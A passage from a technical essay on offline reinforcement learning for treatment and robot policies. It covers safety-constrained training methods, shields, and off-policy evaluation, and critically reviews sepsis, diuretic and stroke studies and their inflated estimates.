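Offline RL has the clearest advantage when nobody in the records did the whole task well but different people did different parts well. The table shows total scores from Kostrikov and colleagues' simulated robot tasks, including scores for a version of cloning that copies only the most successful 10% of attempts.

| Tasks | Cloning | Cloning the best 10% | CQL | IQL |
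|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking and running (9 tasks) | 466.7 | 666.2 | 698.5 | 692.4 |
| Mazes (6 tasks) | 100.2 | 134.2 | 303.6 | 378.0 |
| Kitchen (3 tasks) | 154.5 | not reported | 144.6 | 159.8 |

The records for the larger mazes contain few or no good complete routes, so a program has to join parts of different attempts. In the four medium and large mazes, ordinary cloning never reached the goal, while IQL succeeded in about 40% to 71% of attempts. The walking records include many good attempts, and copying only the best of them achieved most of the gain over ordinary cloning. In the kitchen tasks, RL made little difference.

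Kumar and Singh also report a test on a real robot that had to open a drawer and take out an object. The training data showed the two parts separately but never the whole task. A policy trained with CQL succeeded in seven of eight trials, and the strongest cloning method failed in all eight.

Copying only the 10% of cases with the best outcomes is riskier in a hospital, because the patients who did best were often the least ill. A program that copied their treatment might learn to treat severe cases as if they were mild.

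Recent medical results offer much weaker support for RL. Sun and Tang's 2025 sepsis policies did not clearly outperform the clinicians, and the policies Frost and colleagues trained on four-hour steps in 2026 did worse than their simulated clinician.

Lee and colleagues' 2025 study of diuretics is more promising. They estimated that their policy would reduce deaths from 6.2% to 5.7%. A one-sided test gave a p-value of 0.03, but the 95% interval ran from a slight increase in deaths to a reduction of about one percentage point. The gain was clearest among patients who passed through either of the two states where the policy departed from usual treatment. Their estimated death rate fell from 3.8% to 2.2%, with a 95% interval for the reduction of 0.4 to 2.8 points.

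In those two states, the policy always gave a diuretic, while the clinicians did so about a third of the time. The patients tended to be older and to have mildly impaired kidneys, which may explain the clinicians' caution. If the clinicians also withheld the drug for reasons the hospital didn't record, some or all of the apparent benefit could be false.

The policy left most states to clinicians and recommended their majority choice in another 22. Lee and colleagues compared the policy with the clinicians' varied decisions but not with a program that always recommended the majority choice, so it is unclear how much of the overall gain came from RL and how much from making treatment more consistent.

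On this evidence, I expect offline RL to beat cloning when decisions vary, the records include the reasons for them, and good decisions are scattered across many cases. Cloning is the safer choice when the records come from consistent experts or contain few examples of the alternatives.

### Choosing settings without live tests

All of these methods have settings that can determine whether the policy works. In supervised learning, a developer tries several values and keeps the one that leads to the fewest mistakes on data held back from training. A developer can't check a treatment policy this way, because there is no list of right answers to compare it with. The program's own Q-values are a poor guide, because the setting that produces the highest ones could be the setting that causes the most overestimation.

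Lee and colleagues instead used weighted importance sampling, which estimates a policy's results by giving more weight to patients whose recorded treatment the policy would probably have chosen. This creates another version of the problem with the 25 drug combinations. If a developer tries 100 equally good settings and each score has an independent error with a standard deviation of one point, the one with the highest score will look about 2.5 points better than it is.

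Their procedure reduces this risk in several ways:

1. They divided the 2015–2018 records at random into training and validation sets, and did this ten times.
2. They trained policies with each combination of settings on every split. The settings included the number of patient states, from 20 to 160, and how to define them.
3. They rejected policies whose estimates rested on too few patients. The measure was the *effective sample size*, roughly the number of equally weighted patients that would give as much information.
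4. They chose the settings that did best across the splits and retrained on all the 2015–2018 records.
5. They tested the final policy on patients from 2019, whom they had not used to choose it.

The researchers also tested versions of the procedure with parts removed. The table shows each version's worst results on the 2019 patients. The estimated death rate under clinicians' care was 6.22%, and the last column shows how often the policy did better than clinicians when the test patients were repeatedly resampled.

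| Data splits | State definitions tried | Estimated deaths | Beat clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | One | 7.46% | 20.2% |
| One | Several | 6.24% | 44.9% |
| Ten | One | 6.00% | 70.7% |
| Ten | Several | 5.70% | 96.7% |

A developer who used only one split and one state definition could, with an unlucky split, have got a policy that looked worse than the doctors. All four versions left decisions to clinicians in states where the choice seemed to matter little. When the researchers removed that feature, no policy reached an effective sample size of even 10% of the validation set, so they couldn't get a reliable estimate.

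This is a sensible procedure for a hospital to copy, but it has been tried here on data from only one hospital. Repeated splits also can't correct an error that affects every split, such as a missing measure of severity, or show which of two settings is better when their scores are close. In the diabetes study, CQL scored 3.65 at $\alpha = 1$ and 3.80 at $\alpha = 0.8$, but the standard deviations across three random splits were about 1.0 and 1.6. In such cases, the developer should choose the setting that departs less from current practice, unless doctors have good reason to think that current practice is the problem.

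### Why familiar actions can still be harmful

All these methods check whether an action is familiar from the data, but a familiar action can still be dangerous. In 1.9% of relevant cases, the doctors in the diabetes study broke a rule against starting patients over 70 on sulphonylureas, a class of drugs that lower blood sugar. The database has more than a million visits, so even an uncommon mistake may have enough examples to look well supported. An unfamiliar action may also be harmless, such as a dose between two that doctors often use.

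Familiar actions can also add up to an unfamiliar treatment. Two litres of fluid in four hours may be reasonable for a patient who has just arrived in shock. If a policy gave that amount at all 18 decisions over three days, the patient would receive 36 litres. A program whose state leaves out earlier fluids could classify each dose as ordinary. Even with a complete state, penalties on rare actions may not stop this in time, because a policy can still reach unfamiliar states once it is in use, as Kumar and colleagues note.

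Developers have to specify unacceptable harms separately, through cost limits or rules that block particular actions. Pessimism can cause problems if the policy later learns from live interaction, because its Q-values may be too low.

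## Building safety limits into offline training

The simplest way to discourage a harm is to subtract points for it, but because rewards are added together, enough benefit elsewhere can outweigh a fixed penalty. Suppose a warehouse robot earns one point for each box it moves and loses 1,000 for hitting a person. A careful policy moves 500 boxes a day and hits nobody, while a faster one moves 700 and hits someone every ten days. Over ten days the careful policy earns 5,000 points and the fast one 6,000, so training would select the fast policy even though it injures people.

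Raising the penalty to 3,000 reverses the ranking, but only until better motors let the fast policy move 900 boxes a day. A penalty of a million points is too high, because a robot that moved 500 boxes a day and hit someone once in five years would score worse than one that never moved.

Medical rewards have the same weakness. Yan and colleagues point out that many recent sepsis programs base the reward on SOFA, a score that rises as organs fail, and that this can't guarantee the patient is safe at every step. Their own system's reward at each step is one divided by the SOFA score. By itself, this reward would total about 1.6 points for a patient who scores 12 once and then 2 three times, but only 1 point for a patient who scores 4 at all four steps.

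### A price on harm

The usual remedy is to measure the harm separately, as a *cost*, and set a limit on it. The program then has to solve

$$\max_\pi\; J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le \kappa,$$

where $J_r(\pi)$ is the policy's average total reward, $J_c(\pi)$ its average total cost and $\kappa$ the cost limit.

Most methods turn this into an ordinary reward problem with a *Lagrange multiplier*, $\lambda$, which acts as a price on harm. The program maximises

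$$J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - \kappa\big),$$

and adjusts $\lambda$ as it goes. The price rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls, though never below zero, while the policy is under it. The developer chooses how much harm is acceptable, and the algorithm finds the penalty that achieves it.

Suppose the robot may average at most five near misses a day, where a near miss means coming too close to someone. The fast policy moves 700 boxes a day with ten near misses, and the careful one moves 500 with two. With no penalty for near misses, the fast policy wins. The program then raises the penalty until it passes 25 points per near miss, where the careful policy becomes better. But the careful policy is under the limit, so the program lowers the penalty again and may switch back. Using the fast policy on three days in eight would average five near misses and 575 boxes a day, which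 satisfies the limit even though the robot has ten near misses on each of those three days.

In offline training, the program can't run the policy and count the near misses, so it has to estimate from records how many the policy would cause. If the estimate is too low, the penalty for near misses will also be too low. A penalty that suits the records may also be wrong if the policy later learns from live interaction.

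### Constraints-penalised Q-learning

Combining a cost limit with a rule that keeps the policy close to the recorded behaviour can fail, as Xu, Zhan and Zhu (2021) explain in *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*. If the records mix safe and unsafe behaviour, a policy that stays close to them will copy some of the unsafe actions. Discarding the unsafe records avoids that, but also discards useful actions that were part of an unsafe run.

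Their method, CPQ, has three steps:

1. The program learns a second Q-function, $Q_c(s,a)$, which estimates future cost in the way that ordinary Q-values estimate future reward. It raises this estimate above the limit for out-of-distribution actions, so that it treats unfamiliar actions as unsafe.
2. It learns the reward Q-values, $Q_r$, with the target
$$r + \gamma\,\mathbb{1}\{Q_c(s',a') \le \kappa\}\,Q_r(s',a'),$$
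which counts the future after an unsafe action as worth nothing.
3. It trains the policy to choose actions with high reward Q-values, again counting unsafe ones as zero.

For example, suppose the limit is two harmful episodes per patient. Dose A has a reward Q-value of 80 and an expected 1 harmful episode, while dose B has a Q-value of 90 and an expected 3. Dose C has a Q-value of 95 and an expected 0.5, but doctors almost never gave it, so CPQ raises its expected episodes to about 3. B and C are now over the limit, so their Q-values count as zero and the program chooses A. Zero works as a penalty here only because the rewards are never negative. If the program lost points for deaths instead of gaining them for survival, zero would be the best possible score.

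Xu, Zhan and Zhu tested CPQ on three simulated robots, with the force applied by the motors as the cost. Half of the training data came from a safe policy with low rewards and half from an unsafe one with high rewards. CPQ stayed within the limit and got higher rewards than the simpler combinations. It was sometimes more cautious than necessary because it misclassified familiar actions as unfamiliar.

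### Budgets and feasible regions

The constrained decision transformer, introduced in 2023, uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. It predicts the next action from recent events, the reward still wanted and the amount of unsafe behavior still allowed, without weighing reward against a penalty. Because the safety limit is an input, the developer can change it after training, whereas CPQ has to be retrained.

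The drawback is that the model treats the cost limit as a target to hit. *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Su, Peng and colleagues, 2025) argues that a cost limit is different from a reward target, since a policy that stays below the limit still satisfies it. The recorded data may contain few runs with costs close to the limit, so the model has little to learn from in the region where a small error causes a violation.

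FISOR, a method from 2024, aims for no safety violations at any step. It estimates which states are feasible, meaning that some policy could remain safe from there on, and seeks reward only through actions that keep the system in those states. Because of this caution, it usually earns less reward than methods that allow a limited amount of violation.

### The shared benchmark

Researchers mostly compare these methods on DSRL, a collection of datasets for 38 simulated tasks. In 21 of them, simple robots push objects, reach goals or run under a speed limit. Eight involve running between boundaries or circling inside a safe area, and nine involve driving in traffic. Researchers divide a policy's total safety violations by the allowed number, so any score up to 1 counts as safe.

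Three recent methods have done well on it.

*Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues, 2025) presents O3SRL, a method that addresses the unstable penalty weight on safety costs. The main version has five possible weights between 0 and 5. In each round, it picks one, multiplies the recorded costs by it, subtracts the result from the recorded rewards, and runs ten updates of an ordinary offline RL algorithm. If the resulting score is low, the method becomes more likely to pick that weight again. High weights give the lowest scores when the policy is over the safety limit, so the method uses them more. This avoids having to estimate the policy's cost separately in every round. The theoretical guarantee covers an average of the policies from all rounds, but the practical version keeps only the last one to save memory.

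Su and colleagues' method, Boundary-to-Region, changes the records instead. It removes every run that exceeded the limit and relabels the rest as if each had started with the full budget. With a limit of 10, a run that used 4 would start with 10 and end with 6 left. The model therefore learns from all the safe runs that a budget of 10 permits many behaviours, including ones that use little of it. The method stayed within the limit in 35 of the 38 tasks. The three failures were circling tasks, where it reached 1.36 to 2.14 times the limit. In those tasks, the high-reward runs in the records were also the ones that used the most budget. The reported scores are averages over three limits, so a policy could exceed the strictest limit and still be counted as safe.

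This filter is less reliable in medicine, where it would keep the record of a patient who received a dangerous dose but happened not to be harmed.

*Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines a sequence model with Q-functions that estimate reward and cost. During training, the Q-functions push the model towards actions with more reward and less cost. In use, the model proposes several actions, discards those whose estimated cost exceeds the remaining budget, and takes whichever of the rest has the highest estimated reward. The model met the cost limit in all 38 tasks.

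The table shows how many tasks each method completed within the limit in two of these studies. The first two columns cover the same eight running and circling tasks.

| Method | 8 tasks, limit 5 (Chemingui and colleagues) | Same 8 tasks, limit 10 (Hu and colleagues) | All 38 tasks, limit 10 (Hu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning only the safe runs | 1 | 8 | 37 |
| CPQ | 5 | 8 | 27 |
| Constrained decision transformer | 2 | 7 | 23 |
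| FISOR | 6 | 8 | 33 |
| O3SRL | 8 | not tested | not tested |
| Q-learning penalised transformer | not tested | 8 | 38 |

At the looser limit, copying the safe runs, known as cloning, was almost as safe as the newest method. The newest method mainly earned more reward, especially in the driving tasks, where it averaged 0.71 against 0.36 for cloning. At the tighter limit, cloning failed in seven of the eight tasks, so a developer with a strict limit has more reason to use a specialised method.

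The limit accounts for only part of the difference between the columns. Hu and colleagues ran each method with several settings and reported the highest-reward setting that was safe in the simulator. This favours settings that only just pass. In 13 of the 38 tasks, their own method's cost was at least 90% of the limit, and some of those policies might fail on new runs.

A hospital couldn't choose settings this way, because it would have to try each policy on patients first. The benchmark is also easier than a clinic or factory. The simulator reports the cost of every step exactly, whereas hospitals rarely record how much harm each dose did. The benchmark has no equivalent of a doctor who gives sicker patients more of a drug for reasons missing from the data. Its records also contain many examples of bad behaviour to learn from, while careful doctors and factory operators leave few. In Su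 and colleagues' tests, a program that copied all the recorded behaviour had average costs of two to three times the limit. Success on DSRL is therefore good evidence that an algorithm can balance reward against a known cost, but weak evidence that a particular treatment policy is safe.

### Keeping patients within recorded territory

OGSRL, Yan and colleagues' method for medical treatment, adds a limit on how far patients' conditions may drift from those in the records, because restricting actions alone can't prevent such drift. It trains a classifier, the *guardian*, to recognise combinations of patient condition and dose that the records support. The method counts departures from these combinations and sets a separate limit on them. The policy then learns by treating simulated patients, whose responses come from similar cases in the records.

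The researchers applied the method to 18,923 intensive-care stays for sepsis. They set limits on two signs of harm: oxygen saturation below 92% and urine output below 0.5 millilitres per kilogram per hour. Their policy had an estimated death rate of 1.4%, compared with 6.3% under the clinicians.

This 78% reduction is hard to believe. It would mean that better doses of two common treatments could prevent nearly four in five deaths, and the estimate comes from the same kind of records that can give the policy a wrong picture of how sick patients were. The comparison with and without the guardian is more informative. Without it, the policy matched the clinicians' decisions about 0.004% of the time, and with it about 55%. The version without the guardian still appeared to reduce unsafe oxygen and urine readings, although its average reward was about a tenth of the clinicians'. So a policy can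 satisfy medical limits in a simulation while giving treatment so unusual that the simulation's predictions are unreliable.

The guardian also offers no protection against a familiar but harmful treatment, so the developer has to include that harm as a cost.

### What an average limit allows

Most of these methods limit safety violations only on average, which can hide rare disasters. A policy that commits no violations in 99 episodes and 100 in the next averages one per episode, so it meets the same limit as a policy that commits exactly one every time. If each violation is a brief drop in a patient's oxygen level, 100 in a row could kill the patient.

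This also happens in published results. In a simulated drone task, O3SRL's average cost across three separately trained policies was 0.68 of the limit, with a standard deviation of 1.18. Since costs can't be negative, these figures imply that one policy had about twice the permitted cost and the other two had almost none. The method passed because its average was below the limit, but a company that installed the policy with the high cost would have had an unsafe drone.

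A *tail limit* caps the average cost of the worst cases, such as the worst 1%. In the example above, this average is 100 for the first policy and 1 for the second, so a tail limit of 5 would reject the first. Estimating this average reliably takes a lot of data. Among 2,000 test patients, the worst 1% is only 20 people, and far fewer of them may have received treatment like the new policy's.

A limit at every step prevents good periods from compensating for bad ones, but small risks at each step still add up. If a policy has a 1% chance of a violation at each of 18 decisions, and the chances are independent, about one patient in six will have at least one violation. OGSRL's guardian is therefore designed to keep the whole course of treatment within what the records cover with high probability, though in practice it approximates this with an average cost. A strict limit on the patient's condition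 may also be impossible to meet, because some patients arrive with oxygen saturation already below 92%.

A hard rule on actions avoids that problem, since a program can always refrain from giving a particular dose. A hard rule is the better choice for a harm that experts can describe in advance, such as starting metformin in a patient with very poor kidney function, because no expected benefit can outweigh it. Cost limits make more sense for harms that doctors accept in moderation, such as those from extra fluid. A developer who uses an average limit should also examine the worst cases and test every policy separately.

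### Shields

A *shield* enforces hard rules by removing unsafe actions from the policy's choices. The simplest version is a list of forbidden actions that software checks just before the system acts. More advanced shields also block actions that are likely to lead to danger later.

These usually require an accurate model of the dangers. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, build one from records instead and apply it during training, so the finished policy never chooses a blocked action. Their method works as follows:

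1. The developer lists the unsafe states and the target states, such as a crash and a safe arrival, and specifies which states can follow which.
2. For each possible transition, the program estimates a probability from the records and adds a margin of error,
$$\eta = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}},$$
where $N$ is the number of times the action appears in that state and $\delta$ is the accepted chance of error for that transition.
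3. The program calculates the worst risk consistent with those margins, assuming that it acts as safely as possible afterwards.
4. It blocks the action if this risk exceeds a threshold $\theta$.

Suppose an action led to an unsafe state in 5 of 100 cases and to the target in the other 95. With $\delta = 0.001$, the margin is about 19 percentage points, so the worst-case risk is about 24% and a shield with a 20% threshold blocks the action. With 50 failures in 1,000 cases, the margin is about 6 points, so the worst-case risk is about 11% and the shield allows the action.

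Galesloot and colleagues combined the shield with SPIBB. Where SPIBB has too few examples, it copies the behaviour policy. The shielded version does the same, but leaves out the blocked actions and divides their probability equally among the allowed ones.

They tested the shield on four simulated problems, including a boat near a waterfall and a maze with two moving ghosts, and repeated each experiment 1,000 times. The shield helped most when data were scarce. With large datasets, performance was similar with or without it. In the maze, the average of the worst 1% of shielded results was better than the overall average without a shield.

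This guarantee is limited because the shield counts only the risk from the current state onward, not the risks already taken. With a 20% threshold, it could allow an action with a 5% risk of disaster at each of 18 decisions, provided a safe option remained afterwards. A policy that took the risk each time would have about a 60% chance of disaster overall.

It also needs far more data than a sepsis database contains. 750 patient groups, 25 drug combinations and ten possible next groups for each make 187,500 possible transitions. With about 14 examples of each combination in each group, a 90% guarantee for the whole model would have margins of error of about 74 percentage points, so the shield would classify almost no actions as safe. The method then allows the actions closest to the threshold, which keeps the program running but loses the guarantee.

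If a system continues to learn after release, the shield has to stay in place at run time. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes such a shield, also built from sampled transitions, whose guarantee covers both learning and use. Prescribing software can refuse a dose or ask a doctor to confirm it, so Yan and colleagues go too far when they consider real-time corrections infeasible in medical treatment.

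Even a simple run-time rule needs current and accurate information. Software that uses last month's kidney test to decide whether to block metformin may approve it for a patient whose kidneys failed yesterday. The system also needs a safe alternative when it blocks an action. A warehouse robot can usually stop, and a sepsis program can hand the decision to a doctor, but an aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so it needs a backup controller that can take over.

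## Estimating a policy's results before anyone is exposed to it

Researchers can test a policy for a simulated robot by running it and counting the crashes, but testing a sepsis policy this way would mean treating patients with it. Developers therefore rely on *off-policy evaluation* (OPE), which estimates a policy's results from data collected under a different policy. The estimated death rate for the diuretic policy, for example, came from OPE.

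### Reweighting the recorded patients

Suppose doctors chose one treatment for each of 100 similar patients. They gave treatment A to 80, of whom 56 survived (70%), and treatment B to 20, of whom 16 survived (80%). A new policy would give each treatment to half of such patients, so the records contain too few cases of B. *Importance sampling* corrects for this by weighting each patient by the probability that the new policy would choose the recorded treatment, divided by the probability that the doctors would. The weight is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for A and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for B. The weighted number of survivors is 56 × 0.625 + 16 × 2.5 = 75, so the policy's estimated survival rate is 75%.

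When a patient needs several decisions, the ratios multiply. Patient $i$ has the weight

$$w_i = \prod_t \rho_{i,t}, \qquad \rho_{i,t} = \frac{\pi(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})}{\pi_b(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})},$$

and the estimate for $n$ patients with total rewards $G_i$ is

$$\hat V_{\text{IS}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i w_i G_i .$$

The estimate is right on average if two conditions hold. First, doctors must have had some chance of choosing every action the new policy would take. Second, their choices must not have depended on anything outside the records that affects what happens to the patient. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020) state both conditions formally in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*.

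Even then, a single estimate can be absurd. Suppose that by chance 30 of the 100 patients had received B and 24 of them survived. For a policy that always gives B, each would have a weight of 5, and the estimate would be 120 survivors per 100 patients. *Weighted importance sampling* avoids this by dividing by the total weight instead of the number of patients:

$$\hat V_{\text{WIS}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i G_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

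This gives 80%. The estimate is always within the range of the recorded outcomes, but it is biased when only a few patients have much weight. If only one patient matches the policy, the estimated survival rate is either 0% or 100%.

Both versions need the probability that doctors would choose each action, which a hospital has to estimate, usually by behavioural cloning. *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026) describes mixing 5% of uniformly random choice into the cloned policy. With 25 actions, this keeps every estimated probability at 0.2% or higher, so no single decision can multiply a patient's weight by more than 500. Smaller errors still compound over a series of decisions. If doctors chose an action 90% of the time and the model's estimate is 80%, a patient who received such actions 18 times in a row would get a weight about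 eight times too high.

### Effective sample size

Suppose there are 20,000 sepsis patients with 18 dosing decisions each, and a new policy always recommends one particular dose in a given state. Any patient who ever received a dose other than the recommended one has a weight of zero. The table shows how many patients are expected to match the policy at all 18 decisions, depending on how often doctors choose the dose it recommends. The margins of error assume that 20% of the matching patients die.

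| Agreement per decision | Expected full matches | Margin of error on the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.08 | no estimate possible |
| 70% | 33 | 14 points |
| 80% | 360 | 4 points |
| 90% | 3,000 | 1.4 points |
| 95% | 7,900 | 0.9 points |

At 50% agreement, a hospital would need nearly 800 million patients to get the 3,000 matches that 90% agreement provides.

The *effective sample size* extends this count to patients with unequal weights:

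$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

If 3,000 patients have the same weight and the rest have a weight of zero, the effective sample size is 3,000. If nine patients each have a weight of 1 and one other patient has a weight of 91, the effective sample size is about 1.2, because the estimate depends almost entirely on that one patient.

The policies that differ most from the doctors' decisions are therefore the hardest to check. In the example with treatments A and B, the policy that splits patients evenly has an effective sample size of 64 out of 100, while the policy that always gives B has 20. A policy that copies the doctors exactly keeps all 100 but can't improve on them. A policy that overrules them on most decisions could save or kill many people, and it's hard to estimate which because the records include almost no patients who were treated as it recommends.

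The effective sample size depends on how many decisions the policy changes. Suppose it leaves 16 of the 18 decisions to the doctors, and doctors would have chosen its action half the time in the other two. The effective sample size is then a quarter of 20,000, or 5,000. With six changed decisions, it falls to about 310. The diuretic policy could be evaluated largely because it left the decision to doctors in most patient states.

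### Fitted Q-evaluation

*Fitted Q-evaluation* (FQE) does not require patients who match the policy from start to finish. It fits a Q-function to the policy $\pi$ under test by repeating

$$Q_{k+1} = \arg\min_Q \sum_{(s,a,r,s')\in D}\Big(Q(s,a) - r - \gamma\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s')\,Q_k(s',a')\Big)^2 .$$

FQE uses the average Q-value of the actions that $\pi$ would choose in the next state, rather than the highest Q-value as in Q-learning, so it does not favor overestimated actions. It then estimates the policy's value by averaging these Q-values over the patients' starting conditions.

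Like Q-learning, FQE can combine parts of different patients' stays, and it doesn't need to know how likely the doctors were to choose each action. However, the state has to include everything relevant, the model has to be flexible enough to represent the true Q-function, and the records have to cover the policy's actions. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that evaluating a policy requires less coverage than finding the best one, because the records only need to cover the situations that the tested policy would bring about. Where coverage is missing, the model extrapolates, and the final estimate doesn't show that it has done so.

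Developers sometimes skip this step and report the Q-values that the program learned in training, which tend to be too high. FQE can also overestimate a policy's results. It produced the inflated predictions in the simulated diabetes study, where Frost and colleagues had fitted it to the same distorted records they used to train the policies.

### Doubly robust estimators

A *doubly robust* estimator starts with a Q-function, usually from FQE, and uses importance weights to correct its errors. The version in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) works backwards through each patient's stay:

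$$\hat V_t = \hat V^{\pi}(s_t) + \rho_t\Big(r_t + \gamma \hat V_{t+1} - \hat Q^{\pi}(s_t,a_t)\Big).$$

The part in brackets is the difference between what happened after an action and what the Q-function predicted. Suppose the Q-function predicts 90% survival with treatment B, but only 16 of the 20 patients who got it survived. For a policy that always gives B, each of the 20 has a weight of 5, and their survival rate was 10 points lower than predicted. The correction is 20 × 5 × (−10)/100 = −10 points, which lowers the estimate to 80%.

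If the model is right, the differences average zero and wrong weights do no harm. The estimate is therefore right on average if either the model or the weights are correct. If the model wrongly predicts 90% and the developer also wrongly believes doctors gave B only 10% of the time, the correction doubles and the estimate is 70%.

Thomas and Brunskill extended the estimator in *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* and reported that its squared error was often orders of magnitude lower than that of existing methods. Many medical studies now use a weighted version of the estimator.

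### When the estimates disagree

These methods can give widely different estimates on sepsis data. In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to propose doses like clinicians' and a separate Q-function to choose among the proposals. They tested several policies on data from 500 patients, with a reward of 1 for survival and −1 for death.

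| Policy | Doubly robust estimate | FQE estimate | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 0.667 | 0.567 | 500 |
| Random doses | −1.498 | 0.395 | 1.0 |
| Earlier type of RL policy | −0.517 | 0.646 | 1.0 |
| Small network that imitates clinicians | −0.481 | 0.583 | 2.5 |
| Language model with Q-function | 0.881 | 0.685 | 1.9 |

The doubly robust estimate for random doses is lower than the value if every patient had died, while the FQE estimate is positive and not far below the clinicians'. The earlier type of RL policy scores far below the clinicians on one method and above them on the other. Even the network that imitates clinicians has an effective sample size below three, because small differences in its probabilities compound over a stay.

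The new policy beat the clinicians by both methods, and the 95% interval for its doubly robust advantage was 0.091 to 0.300. That interval looks narrow for an estimate that effectively rests on two patients. Pei and colleagues calculated it by resampling patients while keeping the fitted models fixed, so it doesn't account for errors in those models. They also capped extreme ratios, which affected 47% of decisions. They reasonably consider agreement between the two methods more informative than either result alone, but the doubly robust estimate uses FQE's predictions, so an error in those predictions can affect both.

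At a second hospital, Pei and colleagues evaluated policies that departed less from what clinicians already did. They blended every policy with the clinicians' estimated behaviour until the main candidates reached a minimum effective sample size and no patient had too much weight. The estimated advantage was 0.058, with an interval from −0.043 to 0.172. The patients and the choice of actions also differed from those at the first hospital, so the blending may explain only part of the drop.

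Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, tested the evaluation methods by including policies that no doctor would defend. These policies gave random doses, always gave the lowest or highest dose of both drugs, or followed other simple rules. The researchers compared ten policies on nine measures, in 13 groups of sepsis patients and with three reward designs. They repeated each evaluation five times, for a total of 17,550.

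With a reward based on vital signs and death, the clinicians' actual average was −4.39. Weighted importance sampling scored random dosing at −3.84, better than the clinicians and three of the four RL policies. Three quite different policies all scored −4.58, probably because the same few patients dominated all three estimates. The doubly robust scores of all ten policies were between −0.14 and −1.55, so every policy appeared to beat the clinicians, and giving every patient the highest dose of both drugs ranked second.

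When the reward depended only on survival, RL generally beat the simple policies, and conservative Q-learning did better than imitation in some groups of patients. Luo and colleagues are still right to recommend including simple policies in every study. If an evaluation method ranks random doses above the doses doctors chose, the developer has little reason to believe its result for the new policy.

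### An apparent gain in stroke treatment

A convincing evaluation can also be wrong. In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, Rhee (2026) studied drugs that prevent further clots after a stroke, using a registry of 129,033 patients from 20 South Korean hospitals. The main analysis covered 44,894 patients admitted after treatment guidelines changed in 2018. A policy chose from six treatment options twice per patient, once in the acute phase and once at discharge. The reward depended mainly on disability three months later, measured on a scale from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death).

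Rhee trained a policy with conservative Q-learning and used FQE to estimate its gain over the doctors. The first estimate was +0.0069. Adding a penalty for patients who deteriorated within 72 hours raised it to +0.0101 (p = 0.0002). One point on the disability scale is worth 0.167, so this gain was only about a sixteenth of a point per patient. Many readers would still have taken the result as solid evidence of improvement.

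Rhee then trained a model to predict each patient's disability from information available before treatment, and changed the reward to the difference between actual and predicted disability. Rhee did the same for early deterioration, using a second model.

| Reward | Estimated gain | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disability at three months | +0.0069 | +0.0001 to +0.014 | 0.048 |
| With a penalty for early deterioration | +0.0101 | +0.006 to +0.014 | 0.0002 |
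| Disability compared with prediction | +0.0033 | −0.001 to +0.008 | 0.132 |
| Disability and deterioration compared with prediction | +0.0025 | −0.002 to +0.007 | 0.291 |
| Disability at one year | +0.0133 | +0.006 to +0.020 | 0.001 |
| Disability at one year compared with prediction | −0.0004 | −0.005 to +0.004 | 0.843 |

In what Rhee calls *reward-embedded confounding*, the reward partly measures how ill patients were before treatment. Suppose severe cases score 40 and mild cases score 80, whether they get an intensive or a mild treatment. The two kinds of case are equally common, and doctors give the intensive treatment to 80% of severe cases and 20% of mild ones. Patients on the mild treatment then average 72, and those on the intensive treatment average 48. A model that doesn't fully account for severity will predict an average close to 72 if everyone gets the mild treatment, although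 the true average would stay at 60. If the reward is instead each patient's score minus the score expected for that severity, every patient's reward is zero and the false gain disappears.

This can happen even when the hospital recorded severity carefully, unlike ordinary confounding by something missing from the data. In theory, the adjustment should not change the comparison, because it subtracts the same amount from both policies for each patient. A large change therefore suggests that FQE had counted differences in severity as effects of the policy.

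Severity may not explain the whole drop at three months, because the adjusted reward also left out extra points for avoiding death and for a near-complete recovery. The one-year comparison avoids this problem because neither version of the reward included those points, and the gain vanished there too. The adjustment can also remove some real benefit, up to 27% by Rhee's estimate, but the gain would still be very small after correcting for that.

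A common test for hidden confounding, the *E-value*, did not reveal the problem, because it concerns factors missing from the records and the problem came from recorded severity. The E-value measures how strongly an unrecorded factor would have to be linked to both treatment and outcome to explain a result away. For the gain of +0.0101 it was 18.37, which would normally be reassuring, though Rhee had to use a non-standard conversion to calculate it.

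Importance sampling did not help either. The effective sample size was 93.6 patients, or 0.21% of the total, even though each patient had only two decisions. Some treatments were rare, and the largest weight was about $10^{15}$. A doubly robust estimate with capped weights differed from the first FQE result by 0.055, eight times the gain it was meant to confirm. The Q-values from training were the least reliable, at 5 to 131 times the FQE estimates across about 450 training runs.

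The study is much stronger as a demonstration of how a false gain can pass the usual checks than as a test of whether RL could improve stroke care. It is a weak test because doctors at these hospitals already followed the guidelines closely and 98.3% of the patient information stayed the same between the two decisions, so there was little for a sequential method to exploit. The p-values are also likely to be too small, because they come from 15 runs that shared much of their training data.

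Rhee turned these checks into a six-step list:

1. Report FQE. If the program's own Q-values give an estimate at least twice as high, don't rely on them alone.
2. Use importance sampling only if the effective sample size is at least 10% of the patients.
3. Calculate how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to explain the gain.
4. Remove the patients' predicted outcomes from the reward and estimate the gain again.
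5. Compare the result with methods for estimating treatment effects that don't use RL.
6. Check whether the findings hold across groups of patients and hospitals.

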